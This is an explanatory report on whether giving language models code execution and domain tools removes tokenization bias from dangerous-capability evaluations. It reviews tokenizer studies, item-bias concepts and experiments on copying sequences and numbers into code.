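# Whether code execution and domain tools remove tokenization bias from dangerous-capability tests

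## What is tokenization bias, and what counts as removing it?

A program called a tokenizer prepares text for a large language model by cutting it into chunks, called tokens, and replacing each with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of the letters themselves and predicts further numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single letter or a run of punctuation. Developers choose how to cut the text before they train the model, and their methods differ. The choice hardly matters for summarizing a contract, but it can matter for a DNA sequence, the notation for a molecule or machine code, where one character may change the answer.

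Text of that kind turns up in dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm, usually with biological or chemical weapons or by breaking into computers. Developers run these tests before a release because their safety policies tie stronger safeguards to the results. Governments run them to get results that don't come from the company selling the model. Both then compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's model with another's. If the tokenizer affects part of a score, a model can look safer than it is, and the difference in capability between two models can look larger than it is.

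Tokenization bias is a difference in success on a test item (one question or task) caused by how the tokenizer splits the item's text, rather than by the capability the item is meant to measure. The obvious remedy is to let the model pass the text to software that works on exact characters. This could be Python or a domain tool, such as Biopython for biological sequences, RDKit for molecules, or a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions. Whether this removes the bias depends largely on how removal is defined.

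### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current language models use some version of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a file compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that translation systems could handle words absent from their training data. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every adjacent pair in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary and recounts with the new unit in place. It stops after a preset number of merges, so the final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one entry per merge.

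In their toy example, the training text is the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to an end-of-word marker, the next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth builds "er" at the end of a word. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower", which is not in the training text, becomes "low" and "er".

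The procedure does not take meaning into account. *DNA Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for genetic sequences, with A, T, C and G as the starting vocabulary. A tokenizer built that way at least reflects which runs of bases are common in DNA. A general-purpose chat model's tokenizer is fitted mostly to prose and program code, so it splits DNA strings using merges learned mostly from that text.

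So two tokenizers will split the same text differently if their training texts differed, if one made more merges than the other, or if their designers added different rules by hand. For example, the rules for numbers differ, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cutting long numbers into groups of up to three digits, while Llama and PaLM split them into single digits (Li and von Werra, 2025, *Tokenization with Character Resolution*). Tokenizers also split ordinary words differently. According to course slides from San Diego State University, GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens and GPT-4's cuts it into six, because the later tokenizer splits "establishment" in two. In the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a French sentence about buying a train ticket takes 19 tokens with GPT-4 and 15 with GPT-5.

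The table shows how two tokenizers would split the nine-base DNA sequence ACGTAACGT. Both tokenizers are invented for illustration, and the splits were worked out by hand from their merge lists. Tokenizer P joins A with C, then G with T, then AC with GT. Tokenizer Q joins T with A, then C with G, then A with CG.

| String | Tokenizer P | Tokenizer Q |
|---|---|---|
| ACGTAACGT | ACGT · A · ACGT | ACG · TA · ACG · T |
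| ACCTAACGT (third base changed) | AC · C · T · A · ACGT | A · C · C · TA · ACG · T |

The string contains ACGT twice. Tokenizer P encodes both copies as the same number, which makes the repeat easy for its model to spot, while tokenizer Q splits the two copies differently. To count the Ts under P, which has no separate T token here, the model must have learned in training that the token ACGT contains a T. Under Q, one T is its own token and the other is part of the token TA. In the second row, changing one base increases the number of tokens from three to five under P and from four to six under Q. A simple question about a single mutation can therefore be a rather different problem for each model.

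Li and von Werra think BPE generally suits DNA badly, because a genome has no spaces to mark where units begin and end, and its letter combinations, unlike those in English, have no fixed meaning. Their evidence comes from models trained on DNA, so it applies to chat models only by analogy. Chemistry has a similar problem. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, and *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (2025) found that Llama 3's tokenizer needed a median of 41 tokens per string, against 10 once the vocabulary included common chemical fragments. In *From Words to Molecules* (2024), Liao, Yu and colleagues point out that a character-by-character tokenizer splits "Br", the symbol for bromine, in two, and that "C" alone can mean a carbon atom, the amino acid cysteine or just the letter.

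A company's models may share a tokenizer or use different ones, even between adjacent versions of the same model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series under one tokenizer, and DeepSeek V3 and R1 under another. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about language models, reports an experiment in which seven OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts. This makes a shared tokenizer likely, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Anthropic changed tokenizers between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement reports that the new tokenizer produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input, and Willison measured 1.46 times as many on one long prompt. Anyone who compares these two versions on a sequence question is therefore also comparing two tokenizers.

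### Which items are exposed

Some test items require tracking exact characters, such as finding where a six-base site begins in a sequence, counting the carbon atoms in a SMILES string, or identifying the byte that differs between two programs. A model that misplaces a single character gets these wrong, however much biology, chemistry or computing it knows. Other items require knowledge or judgment, such as explaining why an experiment failed, deciding which of two protocols a competent technician would choose, or judging whether a plan has a flaw. These are written in ordinary prose, and how that prose is split into tokens rarely determines the answer.

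Many items mix the two, and the cause of a wrong answer is not clear from the answer alone. *GenomeQA* (2026), which tests general models on genome questions, sorts 200 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro by type of error. In 47% of them, the model relied on a general rule about some sequence element and ignored the details of the case. In another group, the model lost track of the characters in a long sequence and cited a motif that was not in it. Only the second type of error looks like a tokenizer problem, and even that may have a different cause, since models can fail on long inputs for other reasons.

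*PhageBench* (2026), which tests models on the raw genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, lists default tokenizers among its limitations because merges based on frequency may obscure functional motifs. This is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it. Experiments on letter counting, a simpler task, have led to different conclusions about what causes the errors. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) substantially changed a model's accuracy by reformatting the same letters into different tokens, while *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) attributes the errors mainly to the counting itself.

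A gap between two companies' models on a character-dependent item is not enough to establish tokenization bias, because the models also differ in size, training data and nearly everything else. Under the definition, researchers would have to compare a model with an otherwise identical one that uses a different tokenizer, which they usually cannot do.

### Unfair items and unfair tests

Exam designers faced this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a school mathematics test asks how many balls a bowler delivers in seven overs. Two pupils are equally good at multiplication, but only one grew up with cricket and knows that an over is six balls. That pupil writes 42 and the other cannot start, so the difference in their scores comes from their knowledge of cricket.

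The technical name for bias in a test item is differential item functioning (DIF), which means that the item is easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. The groups must be of equal ability because a class that is better at mathematics will do better on nearly every question, even if none of the questions is biased. For language models, each group would be a family of models that share a tokenizer, and an item would be suspect if two families scored differently on it but equally well on the rest of the test.

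DIF can have several causes. A sequence item might favour one model family because its tokenizer cuts DNA finely, or because its developer trained it on more genomics data. Tokenization bias can also exist without producing DIF. Evaluators usually have to estimate overall ability from the test itself, so a tokenizer that made every item a little harder would make the model seem less able, and no item would stand out.

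Measurement invariance, the corresponding property of a whole test, means that the test measures the same thing on the same scale in every group compared. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the idea to argue against giving AI systems personality and intelligence tests designed for people. Under the definition they adopt, test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same expected scores, whichever group they belong to. They call this a necessary condition for valid comparison between populations, and they apply the concern to comparisons between models as well as between people and models. A mathematics test with one cricket question in fifty is close enough to invariant for most purposes, but one with twenty is not. A dangerous-capability test that relies heavily on raw sequences may be more like the test with twenty.

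### What happens in a tool call

A language model can write a program, but the harness has to run it. The harness is the software that surrounds the model during a test and supplies its prompts, tools, files, limits and retries.

The harness sends the model the item and a description of the available tools. The model writes code in an agreed format, token by token, as it would write a sentence. The harness detects the format, pauses the model and runs the code, normally on an isolated machine. It then adds the code's output, or the error message if the code crashed, to the conversation as text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens like any other text. The model either answers or writes more code, until it finishes or reaches a limit. Evaluators call this the tool condition. In the tool-free condition, the model answers without tools.

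For the nine-base string above, a model asked to count the As might write `print("ACGTAACGT".count("A"))`. Python counts the characters without using the tokenizer, and the harness returns "3". But the model first has to copy the string from its prompt into the code (the transcription step). If it drops one of the two adjacent As, Python correctly counts the miscopied string and returns 2. A harness can avoid the copying by putting the sequence in a file and giving the model the file's name. In both cases, the model still has to decide what to compute and what the result means for the question.

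### Three meanings of "neutralize"

When someone claims that tools neutralize tokenization bias, the claim could be about single items, about totals or about comparisons.

For individual items, removing tokenization bias means that, with the tool, a model's chance of success no longer depends on how the tokenizer cut the string. The clean way to check is to hold the model fixed, change the cut, and see whether a difference that exists without tools disappears with them. The cut could be changed, for instance, by putting spaces between the bases, as *PhageBench* suggests for future work.

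The claim that tools remove tokenization bias can mean that the models' overall scores move closer together. This version is the most likely to appear in a results table because checking it takes only one subtraction.

The most demanding claim is that comparisons between models become valid, so that two equally capable models have the same expected score, whoever built them. This is measurement invariance in the tool condition, and testing it requires results for individual items from many models.

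Totals can converge while both of the other claims are false. For example, a test might have 40 items that depend on exact characters and 60 that depend on knowledge and calculation. Without tools, model X gets 30 of each right, for a total of 60. Model Y gets 10 character items and 30 of the others, for a total of 40, and its weakness on the character items is due entirely to the tokenizer. Both models are then given tools in a harness whose code format happens to suit Y. Y's calculations run smoothly, and its knowledge and calculation score rises to 48. X's calls often fail, so its score on those items rises only to 32. Both models still garble long strings when they copy them, so their character scores stay at 30 and 10. The totals are now 62 for X and 58 for Y. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but the tokenizer effect is unchanged on all 40 character items, and the totals also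 reflect how well each model fits the harness.

An easy test also makes scores converge. If the software does nearly all the work, both models may score 98, which hides any real difference in capability as well as the tokenizer effect. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many of these score half their questions in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question scores near the middle of the scale, about where the average person does, and its apparent personality is an artefact of the scoring.

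The reverse can also happen. Suppose X again scores 30 and 30, but Y scores 10 on the character items and 50 on the rest. Both total 60 without tools because Y's greater knowledge and worse tokenizer cancel out. If a tool raises both models to 38 on the character items and changes nothing else, X scores 68 and Y scores 88. The tool has removed the tokenizer effect, and the gap has grown from zero to 20 points.

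## How much does the tokenizer matter when a model has no tools?

In small models, the choice of tokenizer changes average scores by a few percentage points and scores on particular tests by much more. No one appears to have published a comparable figure for the large models that undergo dangerous-capability tests. Measuring this would require training a frontier model twice, which costs far too much. The evidence therefore comes from small models trained for the purpose and from patterns in larger models' mistakes.

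### Fourteen models, fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far in *TokSuite*, first released in December 2025. They trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, with the same architecture, starting values and mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. The tokenizers came from existing models, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and ByT5, whose tokenizer treats every byte as a token. Each model had about a billion parameters and trained on roughly 100 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards.

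The researchers began with very easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the chemical formula for water, and kept the ones that most of the models could answer. They then altered the questions in ways that rarely trouble a human reader, using typos, wrong accents, decorative fonts or formulas in LaTeX (the code scientists use to typeset equations). This gave about 5,000 questions. They measured the relative drop in accuracy. A model that correctly answers 90% of the original questions and 72% of the altered ones has a drop of 0.20 (18 points out of 90).

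The average drop ran from 0.17 for a tokenizer called TokenMonster to 0.27 for one called Tekken. Some of that difference is due to chance. The researchers trained the Llama version twice more from different random starting values, and the three runs gave drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27 with the same tokenizer. Nine of the fourteen tokenizers fall inside that range, so the average drop doesn't really distinguish them. TokenMonster's drop is well below the range, but it also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, at 76% against 88% for the best model.

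The gaps were wider on scientific notation, where the drop was 0.10 for TokenMonster and 0.43 for Tekken. All fourteen models recognized CH4 as methane, but only the Llama and GPT-2 versions recognized the same molecule drawn with letters and dashes. This part of the test is small, though, and the three Llama runs alone ranged from 0.26 to 0.37 on it.

The models also read different amounts of text, from 100 to 477 gigabytes, because they trained on the same number of tokens and some tokenizers pack more text into each token. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text. The four models' drops had ranged from 0.22 to 0.26, and after retraining they ranged from 0.23 to 0.25. The researchers conclude that the amount of text does not explain the differences in robustness. But the one tokenizer that had looked better than the other three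 lost its lead after retraining.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that the models also differ in size, from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. This is because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary needs a larger table to store it. They gave the same fourteen models ordinary tests of language, reasoning and general knowledge, and the best and worst average scores were 4.5 percentage points apart. On one test, which involved analogies, scores ranged from 36% to 82%. This was the largest gap among dozens of tests, so luck must explain some of it, but it is large enough to suggest that a tokenizer can greatly affect scores on one group of items while barely changing the overall score. They also found that scores on spelling tasks correlated only weakly with scores on everything else, so a model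 that does poorly on spelling may still be good at biology.

Another set of experiments gives more reason for caution about small gaps. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained the same small network many times, changing only how she built the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, analysed the resulting models on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. The scores spread only 1.2 to 2.4 times as widely across tokenizers as they would across repeated runs by chance. At the lower end of that range, much of the apparent tokenizer effect is noise.

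It is less clear whether the effect shrinks in bigger models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%, while the average drop was 0.26 for the two smaller models and 0.22 for the largest, which they took as a sign that size helps little. They also tested twenty published models, most of them trained on far more text. The average drop on scientific notation was 0.12 for the published models and 0.28 for their own. The published models differ in too many ways to say why, but more training may well reduce the drop, at least for notation that is common on the web, where SMILES strings for unusual molecules and stretches of viral genomes are much rarer.

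### Counting letters and finding them

*TokSuite* tests whether a model still understands a question after someone alters its spelling. Many sequence items instead require an exact answer about the characters themselves. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) is closer to those items. It sampled more than 10,000 English words of four to ten letters and gave seven models four tasks: count a given letter, count the distinct letters, find a letter's first position, and find its last position. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, averaged 50.3%, and GPT-4o scored highest at 70.7%.

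The table gives the average results. A correlation of 0 means a property had no linear relationship with success, and a negative correlation means accuracy fell as the property increased. The target token is the one that contains the letter in question.

| Task | Average accuracy | Correlation with number of tokens in the word | Correlation with length of the target token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | −0.05 | Does not apply |
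| Count the distinct letters | 48.0% | −0.14 | Does not apply |
| Find the first position of a letter | 43.6% | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find the last position of a letter | 32.4% | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens in a word had very little to do with whether the models answered correctly. The length of the target token mattered more for finding positions, with longer tokens tending to lower accuracy. This makes sense because a model that receives "cinnamon" as a single token must have learned where each "n" sits inside it, while a model that receives shorter pieces has less to recall about each. The relationship is still modest. For GPT-4o, the correlation is about −0.25 on both position tasks, which accounts for roughly 6% of the variation between right and wrong answers.

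Uzan and Pinter's link between token length and errors is also only a correlation. The fourteen *TokSuite* models differ by design in their tokenizers, so a performance gap between two of them is likely due to the tokenizer, apart from chance and the side effects of vocabulary size. In Uzan and Pinter's data, other factors that accompany long tokens could make a word harder. Long tokens tend to occur in long words, and accuracy also fell with word length. A letter inside a long token may also sit further into the word, and on the first-position task, the letter's position (average correlation −0.31) predicted failure better than token length did. Separating these explanations would require keeping the word the same and changing only how the tokenizer splits it.

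These correlations are also of limited use for comparing developers, because they compare words within a single model. They suggest that some words are harder for GPT-4o because of how its tokenizer splits them, but they can't show whether tokenization makes GPT-4o do better or worse than Llama.

All seven models also date from before 2025, although Uzan and Pinter published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026. None is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Current models would almost certainly score higher. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers had already patched the letter-counting task, after chatbots became notorious in 2024 for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". That would explain why it was by far the easiest of the four tasks.

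The conflicting letter-counting experiments of 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. In several of them, researchers inserted extra characters between the letters to force each letter into its own token. Uzan and Pinter make the good objection that this also makes the input longer and unlike most of what the model saw in training.

*TokSuite* gives some idea of how much the unfamiliar format can matter by itself. Putting spaces between the letters produced an average drop of 0.64, one of the largest in the test. The ByT5 version dropped 0.69 even though it reads one byte at a time with or without the spaces, so its loss must come from the unfamiliar format. An evaluator who puts spaces between DNA bases to check for tokenization bias therefore changes both the tokenization and the format, and a fall in the score will be hard to interpret. A rise would be more informative, because the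 unfamiliar format tends to lower scores.

### What happened with numbers

Arithmetic was an early case where the direction in which a tokenizer groups digits clearly affected accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into three-digit groups from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Writing the number with commas, as 1,234,567, makes the tokenizer group digits from the right, as people do. In 2024, Singh and Strouse used this to change the tokens while keeping the model fixed. According to Meister's summary, changing the tokenization alone changed accuracy by about 20%.

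Singh and Strouse also found that the models could convert easily from one format to the other. When a model first rewrote the number in the better format, it recovered the accuracy it had lost. So the model could do the sum, but the original format made it less accurate. The gap was also smaller in larger models, which suggests it may have shrunk further since. The models are several generations out of date, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current ones. Still, rewriting the input before working on it is the same idea as spelling out a word or a DNA sequence.

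How a tokenizer handles digits still seems to matter in small models. Meister measured, among other things, how closely each tokenizer's splits matched the usual grouping of digits by thousands, and found that measures of this kind correlated with accuracy on her tests.

Digit grouping could affect cyber items too, although none of these experiments tested machine code. Analysts usually write machine code in hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte, so 4889e5 is the three bytes 48, 89 and e5. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes would split this into 488, 9, e and 5, so the first token would hold one and a half bytes. A tokenizer that splits every digit would preserve the byte boundaries. We don't know whether this causes mistakes in a large model, and printing the bytes with spaces between them, as many programs do, would avoid most of the problem.

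### Chemical notation

The most dramatic result comes from chemistry. *The Tokenization Bottleneck* continued the training of Llama 3 8B, a small general model, on a mix of chemistry patents, scientific papers, chemistry exercises and ordinary web text. It trained one version with the original tokenizer and another after adding 17,795 tokens, most of them common fragments of SMILES strings. Both versions were trained for one pass over the same text.

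They then asked each version to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The model gave exactly the right molecule in 201 of 4,062 cases with the original tokenizer and in 2,507 with the extended one. On the reverse task, working out the starting materials from the product, its correct answers rose from 22 to 1,366 out of 4,156. It also produced fewer invalid SMILES strings on both tasks with the extended tokenizer.

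But on one task, giving the molecular formula of a SMILES string, correct answers fell from 357 to 77 out of 2,993. To write a formula, the model has to count every atom, including the hydrogens that SMILES usually leaves out. Larger tokens seem to have helped it recognize familiar pieces of a molecule but made it harder to count the atoms in them. This fits the finding that long tokens hide the positions of letters, though the researchers did not test this explanation. The result also means that no single tokenizer is best for every chemistry task. The same change can make one item easier and another harder, which is the pattern that DIF analysis is designed to detect.

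These numbers probably overstate the difference a tokenizer makes between two commercial models. The experiment compares a general tokenizer with one fitted to chemistry, whereas competing chat models mostly have general tokenizers. It also uses a small model and reports one run for each version. A larger model with more chemistry in its training might have learned to cope with the fragments.

Two tokenizers can treat molecules very differently even when they learn from the same chemistry data. In *Where to Cut, How Deep*, Heidenreich (2026) compared BPE with its main alternative, Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and removes the least useful entries. He gave both methods the same 165 basic symbols, the same molecules and the same target vocabulary size, and repeated the comparison in 22 settings.

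In every setting, at most 16% of all the fragments learned by BPE or Unigram appeared in both vocabularies. Unigram also used 29% to 41% more tokens per molecule than BPE. But for 80% to 99% of the molecules, depending on the setting, Unigram made every cut that BPE made, plus others. Heidenreich trained no language models, so his results show how much two models' inputs can differ, but not how this affects their accuracy.

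### DNA and proteins

For DNA, the closest experiments again use models that read only DNA. These models classify sequences or predict their properties, and can't answer questions in English. Even among these models, clean comparisons of tokenizers are scarce. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (2025) points out that existing models also differ in architecture, size and training data, which makes it hard to tell what the tokenizer contributes.

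Existing comparisons favor different tokenizers. *GENEB* (2026) compares DNA models that share a broad architecture and the same kind of training data, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that reads one base at a time scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than two BPE models. In other pairs, BPE scored 0.03 higher than a tokenizer that cuts DNA into fixed-length chunks and 0.13 higher than a custom scheme. *GENEB* concludes that the best choice depends on the model and its training data. *DNACHUNKER* (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, with the same data, training budget and 50-million-parameter model design throughout. A model that learned where to cut the DNA did better than one with BPE, and its advantage depended on how much variation between species the training data contained.

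No one seems to have published a test that trains the same general-purpose model with two different tokenizers and compares the results on DNA questions. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for proteins. Protein notation uses twenty letters for the standard amino acids, and many of these letters also form common English fragments, so a general tokenizer probably splits protein sequences less regularly than DNA. Any estimate of how much this hurts a model's performance would be a guess. Anyone estimating the size of tokenization bias on sequence questions has to extrapolate from results on letters, digits or chemistry.

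### Spelling the string out

A model without tools can still reduce the tokenizer's effect by rewriting the string before it answers. If it puts a space between the bases, as in "A C G T A A C G T", each base will usually become its own token, and the model can then number the bases or count them one at a time. A reasoning model has plenty of room to do this. The same technique improved models' arithmetic in 2024, and it very likely works well on short strings.

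The tokenizer still matters when a model spells out a sequence base by base. To write the bases separately, the model has to know which letters each original token contains and in what order, and a mistake in this step carries through to the answer. A model faces much the same difficulty when it copies a sequence into code.

Longer sequences make this worse. Suppose a model copies each base correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would spell out a 20-base sequence without error 98% of the time, a 300-base sequence 74% of the time, and a 5,000-base sequence less than 1% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and a real model may do much better on some sequences and worse on repetitive ones, where it is easy to lose track of the position. Writing out a 5,000-base sequence one base at a time also takes at least 5,000 tokens, before the model has started the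 task itself.

The controlled experiments left out the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to say how far those models have overcome the problem. *TokSuite* scores a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability, without letting it write anything first, and Uzan and Pinter tested only older models. Spelling out the characters may not fully solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, still lost track of the characters in some long *GenomeQA* sequences, though its tokenizer may not have been the cause.

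Altıntaş and colleagues also tried a remedy that does not rely on the model to work around its tokenizer. They used a published method that converts a model's token predictions into single-byte predictions without retraining. On their Gemma version, it reduced the average drop from 0.26 to 0.17. But it also reduced accuracy on the unaltered questions from 86% to 65% and took hours to run on 40 examples, so it cannot yet replace letting the model write the string out.

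Tokenization bias is therefore least worrying for short strings, as long as the test lets the model show its working. A current reasoning model can probably count the carbon atoms in a small molecule or find a six-base site in a 30-base sequence, whatever its tokenizer. Tokenization can still bias the results on these items if the evaluator demands an immediate answer or tightly limits output.

Tokenization can still bias results on long strings, even with generous limits. The test items most at risk require the model to give an exact position in a long sequence, such as where an enzyme would cut a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), or to find one changed base between two long sequences. The same risk applies to deriving the formula of a large molecule from its SMILES string and finding a particular byte in a long block of machine code.

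## What does passing a string to code remove, and what does it leave?

Running code removes the tokenizer from the calculation, but the model must still copy the pasted sequence into its code. The way the tokenizer splits the sequence can affect how often the model copies it correctly, and a mistake usually produces a wrong answer with no error message.

### One question in five steps

Suppose an item asks for the GC content of a DNA sequence, which is the share of its bases that are G or C. In the nine-base string ACGTAACGT, four bases are G or C, so the answer is 44.4%. A model with Python reaches this answer in five steps.

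| Step | What happens | Can the tokenizer matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | The model receives the question and the sequence as tokens | A little. The model must find where the sequence starts and ends, but needn't know the letters in each token |
| Choosing an operation | The model decides to count the Gs and Cs and divide by the length | Rarely, unless the right choice depends on the letters, such as an N for an unknown base |
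| Copying the sequence | The model writes the sequence into its code | Yes. One wrong token gives Python a different string |
| Running the code | Python counts the characters | No |
| Reading the result | The harness returns 0.444 and the model reports 44.4% | Very little for a number, more if the output is itself a long sequence |

The tokenizer turns the model's tokens back into plain text before the harness runs anything. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) represents a tool call as F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α))), where α is the text of the call, R converts that text into values a program can use, A is the program, and R⁻¹ converts the program's result back into text. The tokenizer affects how the model writes α and reads the final text, but A does not use it. Two models that send the same α get the same result, even if one wrote the sequence in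 three tokens and the other in nine.

Copying a sequence is easier than spelling it out base by base, because the model can write the same tokens in the same order without having learned which letters each token contains. This works only if the tokenizer cuts the sequence the same way in the prompt and in the code. DNA files usually break a sequence into short lines, and a line break can fall in the middle of what would otherwise be one token. Tokenizer P from the earlier example cuts ACGTAACGT into ACGT, A and ACGT. If a line break follows the third base, it cuts the same sequence into AC, G, the line break, T, A and ACGT. To write the sequence on one line, the model must either have learned that AC, G and T make up ACGT or write the small tokens where the large one would normally appear, and Python receives the same letters in both cases.

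How much a copying mistake matters depends on the question. If the model drops one of the two adjacent As in the nine-base string, the GC content rises from 44.4% to 50%. In a 3,000-base sequence, one wrong base changes the GC content by about 0.03 percentage points at most, and many graders would still accept the answer. Copying mistakes matter much more for questions about where an enzyme cuts. One missing base near the start shifts every later position by one, and one wrong base inside a cutting site removes the site. When the model has no tools, the tokenizer also does the most harm on these questions.

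### Supplying the sequence as a file

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) distinguishes two ways of giving data to a model. In pass-by-copy, the prompt contains the data as text. In pass-by-reference, the model receives only a short handle, such as a file name. To open a file, the model writes something like `open("seq.txt").read()`, which is the same length whether the file holds nine bases or nine million.

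The model still has to copy the file name, but a mistake there is easy to notice because Python raises an error saying the file does not exist, and the model can try again. If the model miscopies a pasted sequence, Python runs the code on the wrong sequence without raising an error.

Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, used handles in a chemistry task. Llama 4 Maverick had one tool that turned a SMILES string into a grid of about 2.1 million numbers and another that searched for molecules with similar grids. When the first tool returned the grid as text, the grid exceeded the model's input limit and the run failed. When the harness stored the grid and returned a path to it, the model passed the path to the second tool and finished the task, using about 1,200 tokens on average over 50 runs. The researchers estimate that sending the grid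 through the model would have taken about 20.8 million tokens. The model still had to copy the 16-character SMILES string from the user's prompt into its first call.

A harness can also remove the need for the model to copy a pasted sequence into its code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes Recursive Language Models, systems in which the whole prompt becomes a variable that the model's code can search and slice. The model could then extract the sequence by writing a search pattern.

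Reading a sequence from a file can introduce other errors. The common FASTA format puts a title line above the sequence and breaks the sequence into lines. Suppose a 3,000-base sequence has a GC content of 50% and fills 50 lines. If the model removes the title but leaves in the line breaks, Python will count 3,050 characters and return 49.2%. This error has nothing to do with the tokenizer, and Biopython's file reader avoids it if the model uses it. But a model may also print the file into the conversation to inspect it and then copy the sequence from there, which reintroduces the transcription step.

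File delivery also makes the tool-free condition harder to interpret. A model without tools can't open a file, so the evaluator has to paste the sequence into the prompt. Any difference between the two conditions then combines the effects of the tools and the delivery method. Some tests let evaluators separate these effects. For example, the biology benchmark *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) can supply many of its sequences either as a file or in the prompt.

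### Copying numbers into code

The most direct test of the transcription step is *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), in which Haque, Gupta and colleagues asked 11 open-weight models to copy lists of decimals into Python code. Each number had eight digits before the decimal point and twenty after it, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. In batch A, the model had to assign each number to its own variable. In batch B, it also had to write code that added them up. Each model made 100 attempts at each list length in each batch, and an attempt was perfect if every number appeared in the code exactly.

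| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs, batch A | Perfect runs, batch B | Average share of numbers copied, both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 39% | 63% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. At 100 numbers, the larger gpt-oss model was perfect in all 200 attempts, while six of the 11 models were never perfect. Size does not explain the differences, since Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, was perfect in 94.5% of attempts and Mistral Large, with 123 billion, was perfect in none.

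Occasional slips are unlikely to have caused the drop to zero at 300 numbers. The larger gpt-oss model copied 20,000 numbers without a mistake in the 100-number runs, so its error rate there was probably below 0.015% per number. At that rate, it should have copied 300 numbers perfectly at least 95% of the time. It failed in all 200 attempts, so something else must have changed when the list grew longer.

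The best run at 500 numbers contained only 271 of them. Haque and colleagues think that a cap on output length or a tendency to stop early could explain why even good runs ended well short, but they couldn't check because they did not analyse the raw outputs. In many other runs, the output contained none of the expected numbers. This happened in 45% of outputs at 300 numbers and 56.5% at 500. Occasional copying errors would not produce this. The model may have abandoned the task or rewritten the numbers in another format, which the scoring would count as missing. The software running the models may also have cut off part of a long prompt.

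If there was a cap, the tokenizer may have affected the results for reasons that have little to do with copying skill. Writing 500 of these numbers takes about 5,500 tokens if the tokenizer groups digits in threes and 14,500 if it gives every character its own token, excluding variable names. A cap of 8,000 tokens would let a model with the first tokenizer finish but stop a model with the second about halfway. Evaluators who set the same token limit for every model should expect the same problem with DNA.

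The study doesn't isolate this effect or any other effect of the tokenizer, because the 11 models differ in many other ways. It also used numbers rather than biological sequences and included none of the leading closed models. It shows that success on a short string is weak evidence of success on a longer one, but its failure rates don't reliably indicate how often a current model would miscopy a gene.

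### Newer tests on leading models

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5, to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 strings for each length and type. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly but did much worse on strings with long runs of one letter, where they sometimes stopped early or kept writing the letter well past the end. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for some of these strings.

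*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar weakness. The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on strings made of only two symbols. They also asked the models to turn 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list, which is close to what a model does when it pastes a sequence into code. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. The researchers deliberately chose repetitive inputs, and the measurements repeated in cycles of two to ten values.

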